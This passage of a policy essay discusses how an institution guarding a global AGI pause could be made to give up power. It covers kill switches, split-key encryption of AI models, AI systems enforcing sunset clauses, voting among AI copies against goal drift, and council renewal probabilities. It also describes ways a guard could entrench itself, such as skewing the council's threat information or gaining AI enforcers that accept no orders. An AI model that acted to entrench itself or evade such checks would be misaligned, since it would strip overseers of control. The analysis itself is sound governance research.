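A body guarding a pause would need much of this machinery to do its job. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or settling space without permission in order to stay in power. A pause on irreversible steps would forbid nearly the same things. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the body's machinery whether it meant to give up power.

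AI projects can give outsiders new ways to intervene. Forethought proposes spreading the project's data centers across the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the technology allows, it would also encrypt the AI model and divide it among the nine founders, so that using it would require six of them to agree.

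These measures would guard against an American takeover as long as the project depended on those data centers and nobody kept an unlocked copy. They would do little against a project that had already built other data centers in secret. If each government could use the kill switch alone, any one of them could also end the pause without the others' agreement.

Outside enforcement would be more likely to last if new weapons favored defense, because several states could then keep their independence. MacAskill thinks this is possible, but he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest. Strong defenses would also protect the guard, so its neighbors might be safe from it but unable to remove it from power.

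### Could it lose the means to stay?

A guard that can no longer use its power will leave, whatever its motives. Governments could lend it inspectors and recall them on a set date, and its credentials could expire unless enough opposing states used their shares of a split key to sign new ones. These limits work only if they are in place before the guard becomes more powerful than the states that set them. They also depend on the guard being unable to replace the borrowed inspectors with its own machines.

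AI might supply a stronger limit. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. Such an institution would carry on until something outside stopped it, or until its own goals implied that it should stop. If the goal included an end date, the institution would work to carry out its own closure. MacAskill describes how AI could enforce a constitution, and a sunset clause could use the same steps:

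1. Designers train an AI system to understand the text and to make enforcing it the system's goal.
2. They build every military and police system to obey the text and to refuse orders that would break it.
3. They store copies of the original AI system in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, the operators reload the original and have it check that the others still have the same goal.

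MacAskill compares the last step to asking Madison and Hamilton in person what the US Constitution means.

Several copies can also vote on hard cases. If nine copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, a majority will be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. If they all learned the same mistake in training, the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes against effectively random drift. For other kinds of drift, they suggest frequent resets, tests in simulated crises and tools that show what a system is computing.

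Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that AGI could store complex goals than that designers could give it the right ones and keep them from changing. Researchers still can't reliably do that with today's AI systems. An expiry date is far easier to specify than an instruction to stop when humanity has finished deliberating, but the same method would work just as well for a ruler who set no expiry date. *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible, so it gives little reason to expect that AGI would be used with an expiry date rather than without one.

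Designers would also have to decide whether anyone could change the date. If the AI systems accepted later orders from the guard, the guard could order a postponement. If they accepted orders from nobody, they might disarm the guard during an emergency, and no one could correct an error in their instructions. A compromise would allow one short extension, only with the consent of governments outside the guard.

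Those governments would need to inspect the systems and test them on a simulated closing day before giving the guard any power. The systems that carried out the closure would have to be strong enough to overpower the guard, so they would also need an end date to keep them from becoming the new guard.

### Counting the votes for renewal

Suppose a council of 12 members votes every ten years on whether to renew the guard's mandate, and each member is 70 percent likely to vote for renewal. If they decide independently, the number of votes for renewal follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* votes is C(12, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹²⁻ᵏ, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from 12. Adding up these chances gives an 88 percent chance of at least seven votes and a 25 percent chance of at least ten.

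With a first term of ten years and the same odds at every renewal vote, the guard would last 85 years on average if renewal required seven council votes and about 13 years if it required ten. The higher threshold protects much less when council members don't decide independently or when the guard can influence the council.

| How the council works | Renewal passes with seven votes | Renewal passes with ten votes |
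|---|---|---|
| Members decide independently | 88% | 25% |
| All 12 always vote the same way | 70% | 70% |
| Half the votes fall in alarming years, half in calm ones | 63% | 49% |
| The guard picks four members, who always vote for it | 99% | 55% |
| Seven members can lower the threshold to seven | 88% | 88% |

In the third row, each member is 95 percent likely to support renewal in an alarming year and 45 percent likely in a calm one, which still averages 70 percent. Because alarm raises every member's support at the same time, renewal passes 98 percent of the time in an alarming year, even with a threshold of ten, and less than 1 percent of the time in a calm one. The guard would probably supply much of the council's information about danger, so it could make calm years look alarming. The council therefore needs its own inspectors, and they should not all work for the same government.

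The last row assumes that everyone who wants renewal would also vote to change the rule. Some members might hesitate, but a threshold of ten gives little protection if seven votes can remove it. Changing the threshold should also take at least ten votes, and any change should take effect only after the next renewal decision. The guard should have no part in choosing or paying the members.

Support may also grow with time. Motsenok and colleagues found that people were more willing to extend a harsh policy already in force than to approve the same policy as a new one. If the guard's first term raised each member's chance of supporting an extension from 70 to 80 percent, the chance of getting ten votes would rise from 25 to 56 percent.

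### When the end comes too soon

A threshold of ten makes it easy to stop a guard, whether it has become dangerous or the world still needs it. In his exchange with Ord, Wei Dai worries that people might end the reflection early out of collective overconfidence. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and mostly don't realize it. Ord is more hopeful, but he too thinks the process could take thousands of years. In that time, three council members might block a renewal just because they were tired of waiting.

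The council can compare the risk of ending the pause with the risk of renewing it. Suppose that ending the pause now carries an 8 percent chance of irreversible disaster, and each ten-year renewal halves that chance. Each renewal also carries a 1.5 percent chance that the guard makes itself permanent, which the council considers equally bad. The first renewal removes four percentage points of risk and adds 1.5, so it is worthwhile. The second removes two points, so it is still worthwhile. The third removes only one, so the council should refuse it.

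If the guard becomes harder to remove with every term, the council should stop renewing it sooner. If the added risk doubles from 1.5 to 3 percentage points at the second renewal, the council should refuse that renewal, even though the pause is still reducing the chance of disaster. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and the guard would have an interest in overstating how much the pause reduces the chance of disaster and understating the risk that renewal adds.

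Rivals can also exploit a known date. A government that expects the pause to end in 2040 can store chips, train engineers and finish its designs without breaking the pause, then start building the day it ends. If several governments do this, they will begin a race with years of preparation behind them. The ban would have to cover some of those preparations, and inspectors would have to look for them until the pause ends.

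Having no end date is also dangerous. Forethought warns that if countries outside an AGI project expect it to become a world government, they may steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or even attack it. A believable end date gives them less reason to do these things, but they would also know how long they have to wait.

Giving the guard and the pause separate end dates would avoid part of this problem. The guard's mandate could end after ten years while the ban on superintelligence and space settlement continued under a new body with different leaders. Rivals could not escape the ban just by waiting for the guard to leave, and a council that distrusted the guard could remove it without ending the pause. A very long reflection would then need many successive guards, but no single guard would have to win renewal 99 times.

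A handover could fail because the old guard refuses to go or because the states can't agree on a successor. Nepal's first assembly, for example, expired with no lawful way to elect another. The treaty should name a temporary successor in advance, such as a group of national inspectorates with power to enforce the existing bans but not to add new ones. It should also require the old guard to hand over its weapons and surveillance systems in stages, starting well before the end date, while other governments could still respond to a refusal.
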